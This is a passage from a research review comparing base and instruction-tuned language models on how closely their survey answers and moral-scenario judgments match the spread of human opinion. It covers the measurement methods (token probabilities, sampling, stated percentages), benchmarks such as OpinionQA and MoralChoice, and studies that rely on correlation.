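Sorensen and colleagues report that base models had twice the entropy of tuned ones on average, but averaging the ratios for the six pairs gives about 1.8 on both sets of questions. On the GlobalOpinionQA questions, entropy was 0.96 to 0.99 for people, 1.19 to 1.40 for the base models, and 0.51 to 1.15 for the tuned models. These figures aren't normalized, so they can exceed 1. The base models spread their answers too widely, and every tuned model except Alpaca spread them too narrowly. With natural logarithms, an even split over four options has an entropy of 1.39, about the same as LLaMA's and Gemma's averages. This doesn't prove that the two models were guessing evenly, because the number of options varied between questions, but it fits what the census study found.

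As a control, the researchers randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the spread but removes any link to the question's content. This generally increased the distances from people, so the original answers did carry some information.

The control also shows that putting probability on the right options helped the tuned models at least as much as the base models, so it does not explain the base models' lead. For Llama 2 13B, shuffling raised the distance from Americans from 0.37 to 0.51 for the base model and from 0.53 to 0.67 for the tuned one, leaving the gap at 0.16. In all six comparisons with Americans, the gap was at least as large after shuffling, when neither model's answers had anything to do with the question.

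Sorensen and colleagues conclude only that entropy explains some of the similarity and that something else may explain the rest. Their control suggests that the tuned models were at least as good at identifying popular answers, but it doesn't measure how often the models' top answer was the most popular one.

### Moral scenarios with and without an obvious answer

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly preferable. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian in the street can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In the other 680, neither action is clearly preferable, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

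GPT-4 generated the clear-cut scenarios, and the researchers dropped those that a majority of three hired annotators considered ambiguous. For the ambiguous set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had text-davinci-003 generate more from these, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones.

Scherrer and colleagues gave MoralChoice to 28 models, all tuned, so their results don't show how base and tuned versions differ. Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios. Seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, usually had a clear preference, with an average split of about 80/20. The researchers suspect these preferences came from training on human preferences, because the open models in the sample, which had only been instruction-tuned on academic tasks, were less certain. Google's Flan-T5 XL doesn't fit this explanation, because it is one of the seven but had only academic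 instruction tuning.

### Where the order flips

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) used MoralChoice to test a method in which small models, each trained on one community's writing, supply comments to a larger model. For comparison, it also scored the larger models alone, in base and tuned versions. The target distribution is 100/0 in favor of the preferable action in clear-cut scenarios and 50/50 in ambiguous ones. The score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's token probabilities and the target.

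| Model | Clear-cut (target 100/0) | Ambiguous (target 50/50) | All scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.216 | **0.138** | **0.177** |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | **0.012** | 0.393 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.179 | **0.155** | **0.167** |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | **0.008** | 0.459 | 0.232 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | **0.362** | **0.091** | **0.213** |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.586 | 0.289 | 0.438 |
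| Even guess (calculated) | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Always certain and, where clear-cut, right (calculated) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The calculated rows assume natural logarithms. This is consistent with the published scores for ambiguous scenarios, none of which exceeds 0.4645, the highest value possible with natural logarithms.

The order of the base and tuned versions reverses for Llama 3 and Gemma. Their tuned versions are almost exactly on target in clear-cut scenarios but far off in ambiguous ones, where tuned Gemma behaves almost like a model that is always certain. The base versions aren't simply guessing. For example, base Llama 3's score on clear-cut scenarios is what a constant 87/13 split in favor of the preferable action would give.

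The ranking doesn't flip for Llama 2 7B, because its tuned version is worse on both kinds of scenario. On the clear-cut scenarios it even does worse than a 50/50 guess, which would mean it often favored choices such as running over the pedestrian. A formatting problem seems a more likely cause than a moral one. Llama 2's chat models refused every Moral Machine prompt in one of the tests described earlier, and token probabilities from a model inclined to refuse may mean little.

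The results in the overall column depend on the share of scenarios that are clear-cut. In MoralChoice that share is almost exactly half, and the base versions of Llama 3 and Gemma score better overall. The tuned versions would score better if clear-cut scenarios made up more than about 55% of the set for Llama 3, or 64% for Gemma.

The 50/50 target is also a choice, meant to represent "no clear preference", since nobody had asked a sample of people what they would do in the ambiguous scenarios. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) treats the same 680 scenarios as having one action closer to common sense, even though both are unfavorable. Its example is a driver who has badly injured a deer and can either drive away or kill it to end its pain. People could easily split 80/20 on that.

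Llama 3's scores on ambiguous scenarios correspond to steady splits of about 69/31 for the base version and 96/4 for the tuned one. If people favored the same action as the model, the base version would be closer to the human split on total variation distance when fewer than about 82% of people chose that action, and the tuned version would be closer above that. SimBench, a benchmark from October 2025, measured this kind of crossover on real human answers.

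These results also only approximate majority agreement, because a 100/0 target rewards confidence as well as the right choice, as OpinionQA's sharpened comparison did. The same pairs change places as agreement falls. This flip is the mechanism behind a reversal, but it isn't a reported reversal.

### Top answers on one survey, distributions on another

On OpinionQA, Feng and colleagues also used a measure much closer to majority agreement, counting how often a model's most probable answer was the most common answer in a given demographic group. The baseline prompts didn't name the group, so the baseline figures reflect the models' default answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, they measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answer distributions and those of people in various countries.

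| Pair | Matches with the group's modal answer on OpinionQA, base / tuned | Distance on GlobalOpinionQA, base / tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.1% / 53.1% | 0.360 / 0.435 |
| Llama 2 13B and its Chat version | 36.4% / 44.8% | 0.329 / 0.322 |

The two scores appear to rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo finds the most popular answer more often, but davinci-002 is closer to the human opinion distributions, by 0.075 on average and in all seven countries listed. This reversal is inferred, because the two comparisons use different questions and populations. Feng and colleagues also say they are not certain that the two are base and tuned versions of the same model. They report entropy of 1.07 for davinci-002 on OpinionQA and 0.40 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is consistent with the reversal.

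Llama 2 13B shows no reversal, because the tuned version does better on both scores, though by only 0.007 on the second. This seriously conflicts with the results of Sorensen and colleagues, who used the same dataset and distance measure. They found the tuned model 0.16 further than the base model from Americans' answers, while Feng and colleagues found it only 0.01 further. For OpenAI's pair, Feng and colleagues found the larger gap, 0.08 compared with 0.02.

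The prompts may explain why the two studies differ. Sorensen and colleagues put example questions before each survey question, and something similar widened davinci's lead over text-davinci-003 in OpinionQA. That could explain the Llama result but not the OpenAI one, where the gap was smaller with the examples. The question samples also differed. Two careful studies of the same pair of models can find a large lead for the base model on GlobalOpinionQA in one and a negligible lead in the other.

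### Both sides in one answer

Multiple-choice tests make a model pick an answer, but a chatbot asked about a disputed subject can describe the dispute instead. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compares free-text answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its Chat version. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, a model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a population does, and Overton pluralism if a single response covers the whole range of reasonable answers.

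Lake, Choi and Durrett collected five answers from each model to each of 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the tuned model mostly presented both and was far more consistent from one answer to the next.

The tuned model's answers to the same question were also more alike in wording. Word overlap between two answers, measured as shared word stems as a fraction of all stems in either answer, rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the tuned one. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412, but length doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and overlapped more, at 0.45.

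A distributional score would penalize a tuned model for presenting both sides in every answer. Suppose people split 60/40 between yes and no, the base model answers yes three times in five, and the tuned model says every time that there are arguments on both sides. If "both" counts as a third answer, the base model's total variation distance from people is 0 and the tuned model's is 1. But someone who reads a single answer sees two views from the tuned model and only one from the base model. So low variety across samples isn't enough to show that tuning has removed viewpoints. On a survey, a model with this habit might prefer a noncommittal option, such as the "depends on the situation" that Anthropic's model favored on one GlobalOpinionQA question.

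Lake and colleagues also checked whether the tuned model left out anything useful. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, they looked for content in the base model's answers that was missing from the tuned model's. When much was missing, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer as unhelpful.

This is decent evidence about advice and explanation, but weaker evidence about opinion surveys. An answer that gives both sides doesn't include the share of people who hold each view, so questions that split people 60/40 and 95/5 can be answered the same way. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such an answer can create a false balance if nobody has properly defined which views are reasonable. The label "both" also doesn't show how much space each side received. Lake and colleagues tested small models in English, with GPT-4 as the judge. They say that reduced diversity on subjective questions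 about identity, the kind in OpinionQA, is a separate issue that they didn't study.

### What a pair holds fixed

A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so the tuned version starts with whatever the base model learned about public opinion. Differences between them therefore come from the further training, or from how a test interacts with that training.

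Lake and colleagues added an instruction and three example conversations before the questions they gave the base Llama 2 model, without retraining it. Its answers to the controversial questions grew from 37 words to 203, its word overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.23, and its stances became more consistent. The added text thus moved the base model part of the way towards the tuned one. Giving two versions an identical prompt therefore isn't necessarily an equal test, since the prompt may supply something that only one of them lacks.

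Comparing a base model with its tuned version also treats tuning as a single step, although developers usually combine several. Testing Scherrer and colleagues' suspicion that human preference training makes models certain would require a separate comparison for each stage. Tulu is evidence against the idea that this certainty requires human preference training. Its developers used only supervised tuning, yet its entropy on GlobalOpinionQA was 0.67, close to the 0.61 of Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with human feedback. Alpaca, which also started from LLaMA and had only supervised tuning, had a higher entropy of 1.15.

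## 2024 to 2025: Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated percentages

OpinionQA, Sorensen and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all compared base and tuned models using token probabilities, which tuned models tend to concentrate on one option. From 2024, several research groups tested whether this concentration shows how little a model has learned about the spread of opinion, or only how it behaves when it has to pick a letter. The choice of method affects majority agreement as well as opinion-distribution scores, because it can also change a model's top answer.

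### One question put through each method

Pew asked Americans how important it is to believe in God to be considered good and moral. Meister and colleagues give the result as 54.8% for "important" (option A) and 45.2% for "not important" (option B). The model's answers in this example are invented.

Suppose the model's token probabilities are 0.87 for "A" and 0.027 for "B", with the rest spread over other next words such as "I" or "Sure". Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1 gives 97% for "A" and 3% for "B".

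A researcher can also sample answers by asking the question 100 separate times and counting the replies. Each run is independent, so at a temperature of 1 the counts should be close to 97/3, as long as the model replies with only a letter.

Another way to sample is to ask for many simulated respondents in a single reply, for example as a string of 30 letters. The model conditions each letter on the earlier ones, so it can adjust the mix as it writes, for example to reach 18 As and 12 Bs.

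If the model states that 45% of people would choose A and 55% would choose B, the researcher uses those numbers unchanged as the verbalized distribution.

| Method | Model's distribution (A/B) | Total variation distance from people | Top answer is the modal answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 97/3 | 0.42 | yes |
| 100 separate runs | 96/4 | 0.41 | yes |
| 30 letters in one reply | 60/40 | 0.05 | yes |
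| Verbalized distribution | 45/55 | 0.10 | no |

The stated percentages are about four times closer to people than the token probabilities are, but they put the wrong answer on top.

Token probabilities and separate runs measure what the model would answer, while a stated percentage measures its estimate of what people would answer. A model can estimate this well without ever giving the minority's answer itself. The string of letters falls between the two, because the model writes individual answers but can arrange them to resemble a group's answers.

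A model's own answers can differ greatly from its estimates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, a tuned model, about people's choice of destination. The model gave percentages for 34 or 35 destinations in a single reply, but repeated requests to name one destination produced degenerate distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two methods' distributions was above 0.6 at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.

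### Five tuned models and three methods

The benchmark that Meister and colleagues published in November 2024 compares the methods most directly. It has three sets of questions:

- 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, scored against Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people
- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly
- 235 books, for which 346 people rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to read each one, scored by party and sex

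The researchers told the models which group to simulate. In half the tests, they also gave them five related questions with the group's real answer shares. All the models were tuned, so the benchmark can't show how base models respond to a change of method.

The table gives the average total variation distance from people, and lower is better. Anthropic's interface didn't provide token probabilities.

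| Model | Stated percentages | 30 letters in one reply | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Even split over the options | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Every model did best with stated percentages. That method ranked GPT-4 ahead of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 70B ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while token probabilities reversed the order. With 30-letter replies, Opus dropped from first place to fourth.

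Meister and colleagues call the difference between stated percentages and 30-letter replies the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Error was 9% higher for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% higher for Opus when the models wrote out letters instead of stating percentages. Some of this increase may be noise, because even 30 random draws from the real human answers would differ from the full human distribution by 0.115 on average. By a rough calculation, independent noise of that size would add about 0.03 to each model's error, which is more than half of GPT-4's gap but less than a third of Opus's.

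Token probabilities can be wrong even when the prompt contains the correct distribution. In one experiment, the prompt gave a biased coin's probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The token probability for heads was often far from the given probability. The percentages the model stated and a sequence of 30 flips were both much closer to it.

### How far the advantage of stated percentages extends

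In the averages above, all three sets of token probabilities are worse than an even split, but not on every question set. On GlobalOpinionQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probabilities scored 0.442 and Llama 3 70B's scored 0.455, both better than the even split's 0.486. The books had a large effect on the average. People's ratings of them were spread out enough that an even split scored 0.223, and no model beat that with any method when the prompt named a group without giving example answers.

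The advantage of stated percentages also depends on naming a group. When no group was named, GPT-4's stated percentages on the OpinionQA questions were 0.400 away from the groups' answers, slightly worse than an even split, which was 0.381 away. When a group was named, they were 0.181 away. OpinionQA's main comparison of base and tuned models didn't name a group, so these results give less reason to expect that stated percentages would have fixed text-davinci-003's poor score there.

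Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the shares on the OpinionQA and book questions. Human estimates had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The researchers don't consider the human result a high bar, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party, and asking people to guess what others think is not a normal way to run a poll.

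Stated percentages aren't available for every model either. Llama 2 70B stated percentages as instructed 97% of the time but produced a valid 30-letter string only 3% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did each less than half the time. Studies of small models may have to use token probabilities whether or not they are the best choice.

Later comparisons mostly favor stated percentages for matching distributions. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on ten tuned or reasoning models and four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany, generating 32 million simulated responses. Each prompt described one real respondent. The researchers scored how well the model predicted that person's answer and how closely the predicted answer shares for a group matched the group's actual shares. Stated percentages consistently matched the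 shares best. Restricting the model to choosing a single valid option predicted individuals best on three of the four surveys.

The best method therefore depended on the score, but restricted choice had only a small lead over stated percentages in predicting individuals. On those three surveys, it led by 0.002 to 0.030 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Both methods beat first-token probabilities by at least 0.118. Among the largest models, restricted choice also gave more consistent results when the researchers reworded or reversed the answer options.

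*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models ranked in a broadly similar order whether researchers sampled their answers or asked them to state the distribution, and that the stated distributions were usually more accurate. The main exceptions were models built specifically to imitate human behavior. One of them, Centaur-70B, came second when sampled and last when it stated percentages.

### The first letter and the written answer

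Token probabilities are used to estimate what a model would answer, but a chatbot may not begin its reply with a letter. It may start with "Sure", explain itself first or refuse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable letter differs from the answer the model goes on to write.

They asked six tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. The models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, they kept the refusal option in the count. They labeled 2,070 written replies by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted replies into the answer options. The classifier was 99% accurate on replies held back from training.

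The mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% for the smallest version to 13.3% for the largest. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Refusals caused much of the mismatch (Llama 2 7B refused in 51.4% of its replies), but a considerable share had other causes. For example, one model chose two options when asked how other countries view the United States under Joe Biden.

Majority agreement scores can also depend on whether researchers use the first letter or the written answer. If the two differ on 13% of questions, the scores can differ by at most 13 points. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the limit is 66 points, which is too high to be useful. People almost never refuse Pew's questions, so a written refusal can't match the most common answer. A model that refuses 51.4% of the time therefore can't score above 48.6% if researchers use its written answers. Wang and colleagues didn't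 compare the answers with the public's, so the actual difference between the two methods' scores is unknown.

Stricter instructions to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for every model except one version of Mistral 7B. Adding a sample question increased it for five of the six models. OpinionQA's sample question ended with the answer "C", and with that prompt Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. The model's written answers were much more evenly spread. This supports the suspicion that the "C" also helped davinci's score, although davinci is a base model and may not have reacted the same way.

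For five of the six models, written answers were also more consistent than first letters when the order of the options changed. First-token scores are therefore more exposed to the option-order bias found in the census study. Some of the consistency may come from refusals, since a model that always refuses gives the same answer in every order.

On MMLU, a knowledge test with correct answers, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first letters. For the Mistral models, the two scores differed by less than one point. Grading by first letters can thus make a tuned model look less capable than it is, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

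### Where stated percentages do worse

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, found that stated percentages did worse than repeated samples and token probabilities. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether short texts were hateful, abusive or offensive, using 101 texts from each of three datasets, and compared the model with the people who had labeled the texts. They obtained the model's distribution from the percentages it stated, from ten sampled answers, and from token probabilities averaged over ten runs. They ran the last two methods at temperatures near 0, at 0.8 and at 2.

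The table gives the total variation distance from the human labels, with the sampled answers and token probabilities at a temperature of 0.8. The second column is for the full datasets, which include the 101 texts.

| Dataset | Texts on which all human labelers agreed | Stated percentages | Sampled answers | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
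| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Stated percentages do worse than sampling on all three datasets. This seems to conflict with Meister and colleagues, probably mostly because the questions differ. In the temperature study, sampling did better mainly on texts that all the labelers judged the same way. On those texts, a model that gives the shared answer ten times matches the labelers exactly, while a model that assigns some percentage to other answers is penalized. The survey benchmark uses questions chosen because they divide people.

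The human data also overstate agreement because most of these texts had only a few labelers, usually two or three in one dataset. If 85% of people would call a text harmless, five randomly chosen labelers would all do so 44% of the time, making the text count as unanimous. The study also used only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the least accurate stated percentages of the five models in the survey benchmark. The study is good evidence that stated percentages can do worse than other methods where people agree, but it provides little evidence about divided survey questions.

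Temperature had modest effects that depended on how much labelers agreed. Raising it from near 0 to 2 lowered the distance for sampled answers from 0.26 to 0.22 on MD-Agreement, where labelers disagreed most, but increased the distance from 0.08 to 0.10 on ConvAbuse, where they agreed most.

Raising the temperature flattens a model's answer distribution but never changes which option is most probable, so it can change the distributional score without affecting majority agreement. A tuned model could therefore lose to a base model on distributions at one temperature and beat it at another. The size of the possible effect depends on how concentrated the model's distribution is. For the 97/3 model in the example above, a temperature of 2 gives 85/15, and it would take a temperature of about 18 to reach the public's 55/45.

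Meister and colleagues also chose the temperature that best fitted each set of human answers. This cut GPT-4's distance under token probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. Flattening the distribution therefore can't correct every model, and the method requires the human answers in advance.

### What the model knows and what it does

Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities have systematically understated how well models can represent groups. They advise anyone simulating a survey to ask the model for percentages and then draw the individual answers with a random number generator. On this view, a tuned model that puts 97% on one option may still be able to report that people split 55/45, and its low score reflects a bad way of asking. Liu and colleagues chose stated percentages for their 2025 ranking of countries because of this result.

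In *Speak vs. Know*, the same researchers make the opposing case. The answer a chatbot gives its users depends on its token probabilities, which Liu and colleagues call the behavior distribution. They call the stated percentages the knowledge distribution. A model can score well on its stated percentages even if it never gives the answer they rank as most likely, and then the score doesn't describe the model that people use.

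Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses. A model that replaces a poll needs to state accurate percentages, whatever answer it would give itself. Those percentages are nearly irrelevant to judging whose views a chatbot expresses to its users, because a model could correctly state that 45% of Americans hold a view and still give the opposing view every time it is asked.

Wang and colleagues' findings complicate the second argument, because token probabilities may not describe behavior either. The prompt in *Speak vs. Know* required a single-character answer, so the most probable letter was the model's answer. In an ordinary conversation, the model may refuse or discuss both sides. The closest measure of what users get is a sample of written replies, sorted into the survey's options by a person or a reliable classifier.

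Tuning seems to affect a model's behavior more than its knowledge. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that a base model could already state a target distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.10 on three of five tasks, and below 0.20 on all five. The tuned version was within 0.10 on all five. As the researchers added a larger fraction of the tuning's weight changes to the base model, its sampling became less accurate. If this also holds for opinion surveys, tuned models score worse than their base versions on token probabilities because of how they answer, even when they describe the public more accurately.

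Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this mixture had the same top option as the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. Its total variation distance from people was 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the stated percentages. In one model's country ranking, the mixture moved Mongolia from second place to tenth. The mixture is useful for simulation, but it combines the two things that the researchers set out to separate, and the resulting distribution appears in neither the model's replies nor its estimates.

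### Which reversals depend on the method

*Speak vs. Know* also has the clearest case of a reversal that disappears when the method changes. The table gives its results for three tuned models predicting the answers of people in 66 countries and regions. Higher is better on both scores.

| Method and score | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities, Wasserstein score | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
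| Token probabilities, soft accuracy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.748 |
| Stated percentages, Wasserstein score | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.843 |
| Stated percentages, soft accuracy | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.765 |

With token probabilities, Qwen beats OLMo on soft accuracy but loses to it on the distributional score, by only 0.014. Qwen beats OLMo on both when the models state percentages instead, and the overall winner changes from Llama to Qwen. The split under token probabilities isn't a strict reversal, because soft accuracy is a relaxed version of majority agreement.

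OLMo probably leads because its token probabilities are less concentrated than Qwen's. When the prompt named no country, their average normalized entropy was 0.17 for Qwen and 0.42 for OLMo, compared with 0.77 for people. Qwen loses this disadvantage when the models state percentages, since the entropy of those percentages was between 0.83 and 0.87 for all three models.

The base models' leads in OpinionQA and in the six pairs tested by Sorensen and colleagues were measured from the token probabilities of both the base and tuned models. They are evidence about how the models answer, and they would probably shrink if the tuned models stated percentages for a named group. Neither study asked the base or tuned models for percentages, so it is unknown whether any of the leads would reverse.

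The inferred reversal between davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is more fragile. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed davinci-002 by 0.075 in Jensen-Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, switching from token probabilities to stated percentages reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's total variation distance on that dataset from 0.442 to 0.356. The two distances aren't interchangeable and the prompts differed, but a change of that size could plausibly erase davinci-002's lead.

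The flip between base and tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on Feng and colleagues' moral scenarios was also measured from token probabilities. Asking for percentages wouldn't be a fair check, because it would change the question from what the model would do to what it predicts people would do. The odd result for Llama 2 7B Chat on the clear-cut scenarios looks even less trustworthy, because in Wang and colleagues' test this model's first-token letter choices disagreed with its written answers about two-thirds of the time.

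GPT-4's exaggerated preferences on the Moral Machine dilemmas don't depend on token probabilities, since Takemoto counted the model's written choices.

Studies that use different methods for base and tuned models need the most care. *SimBench* (2025) uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, because every tuned model it checked did much better with stated percentages. If a tuned model wins in this setup, it is better at describing how people answer than the base model is at answering like them. That is compatible with the base model's wins in OpinionQA.

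## 2025 to 2026: Everyday moral dilemmas and norms

Much of the evidence that language models' moral judgments match people's comes from comparing a model's ratings with people's average ratings, or its verdicts with the majority's. A model can do well on either comparison without reproducing how divided people are, because neither compares distributions of answers.

### A correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared text-davinci-003's ratings of 464 short scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from shouting at a waiter to pulling a person out of the path of a car. In one of the five sets, they also checked gender and age groups separately, and the correlation stayed above 0.93.

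Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that a language model's responses "correlated 95% with human ones". This is easy to misread as 95% agreement, but some individual judgments were quite different. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while the model didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

The same model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option in OpinionQA. The two results are compatible because the correlation uses only averages. Dillion and colleagues cite OpinionQA and warn that a language model can stand in for only a single participant. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with text-davinci-003. They couldn't analyze six because the model gave almost the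 same answer on every run to questions about subjects such as politics and moral philosophy.

### What the correlation measures

As with EvalMORAAL's correlations with national averages, a high correlation here shows only that the model's ratings rise and fall with people's. The model could still approve or disapprove more or less strongly than people do. The correlation also doesn't measure how divided people are, because an action that half of people rate −4 and half rate 4 has the same average as one that everyone considers neutral.

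Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the test on 30 of the scenarios with 374 new participants and newer models, and published the averages. GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's. The table gives four of the scenarios, with standard deviations in brackets. The model's standard deviation is over ten repeated answers.

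| Scenario | People's rating, −4 to 4 | GPT-4o mini's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lashing a pony with a whip for escaping its pen | −1.96 (2.04) | −3.58 (0.21) |
| Executing surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 (2.37) | −4.00 (0) |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 (2.19) | 3.86 (0.11) |
| Helping a wheelchair user over a busy road junction | 3.32 (1.01) | 3.76 (0.04) |

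GPT-4o mini's rating was further from neutral than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios, and the average gap across all 30 was about 0.9 points. People's ratings had an average standard deviation of about 1.6, while the model's standard deviation was below 0.3 on all but one scenario.

The 0.99 correlation is also much easier to reach than it looks. People's average rating was at least 2.4 or at most −1.96 on every one of these scenarios, so none was close to neutral. A rule that gives 4 to every action people approve of on average and −4 to every action they condemn also has a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages. On these scenarios, the correlation therefore tests little more than whether the model approves and condemns the same actions as people. The full set of 464 scenarios may contain milder cases on which this rule would do worse.

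Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning, for example replacing traps for stray cats with traps for rats. People's average rating of the traps rose from −2.78 to 1.24, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.96 to −1.59. Over the 30 reworded scenarios, the model's correlation with people fell to 0.53. Part of this drop may come from the choice of items, since the rewording moved many of the average human ratings towards the middle of the scale, where sorting actions into good and bad does less to raise the correlation.

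Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that some of Schröder and colleagues' rewordings confused people too, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 clearer rewordings, on which four models' correlations with people were between 0.89 and 0.95. The models' average error was 0.08 points larger on these than on the original wordings, a difference small enough to be chance. Schröder and colleagues' rewordings raised the error by 1.08 points, but the increase shrank to 0.44 after Dillion, Liu and colleagues adjusted for how confusing people found each item and how much their ratings varied. The reply is convincing about the odder items, but it doesn't rule out that the models also did worse because some items were hard or contested, since people's ratings vary more on those too.

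Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard's team compared text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, while people's averages took 57 values.

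Correlation and mean squared error, which measures the size of a model's errors, can also rank models differently. The 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues reports both. On its 144 moral scenarios, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people, 0.97, but Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error, 0.57 against GPT-5's 1.00. On 36 survey questions about family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation than Llama 3.3 70B, 0.60 against 0.50, but also a higher error, 0.43 against 0.34. Neither score is majority agreement or a distributional score, so these aren't reversals in the strict sense. But they show that which model is "closest to human moral judgment" depends on the score, even among studies that use only averages.

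The same paper also compared answer distributions. Asking a model the same question 500 times gave one of the worst matches with the distribution of people's answers. Asking it for percentages or a standard deviation usually gave a better match, though Qwen's stated percentages were usable for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. GPT-5 could predict to some extent which scenarios divide people, but much less accurately than it predicted average ratings. Its estimates of how much people's ratings would vary correlated with the actual variation at 0.53.

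### Matching the majority's verdict

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' ethical competence. They report that these evaluations mainly test whether a model matches human judgments on selected scenarios. The comparison is usually with one human label per scenario.

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, had much richer human data but reduced it to one label per item. They used 400 rules of thumb about everyday behavior from the social norms dataset Social Chemistry 101. Fifty annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing among five options from under 1% to over 90%. The score counts the steps between a model's answer and the annotators' most common answer, so it treats a 26–24 split between neighboring options the same as a unanimous answer. The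 researchers acknowledge that this overlooks variation among annotators.

The ranking of the 11 models also changed with the prompt. On average across the four sources of rules, Llama 3.1 405B came first with the plainest prompt, Gemini 1.0 Pro came first when the prompt described the options, and Snowflake's Arctic came first when those descriptions were in a table. Llama 3.1 8B went from second place to last. The choice of prompt affected the order more than most of the gaps between models did.

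The clearest recent results on majority agreement are in Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions, with 100 from each of its five domains:

- **commonsense**: whether an action is morally wrong
- **deontology**: whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable
- **justice**: whether someone's expectation is reasonable
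- **utilitarianism**: which of two options is better
- **virtue**: whether a person shows a given character trait

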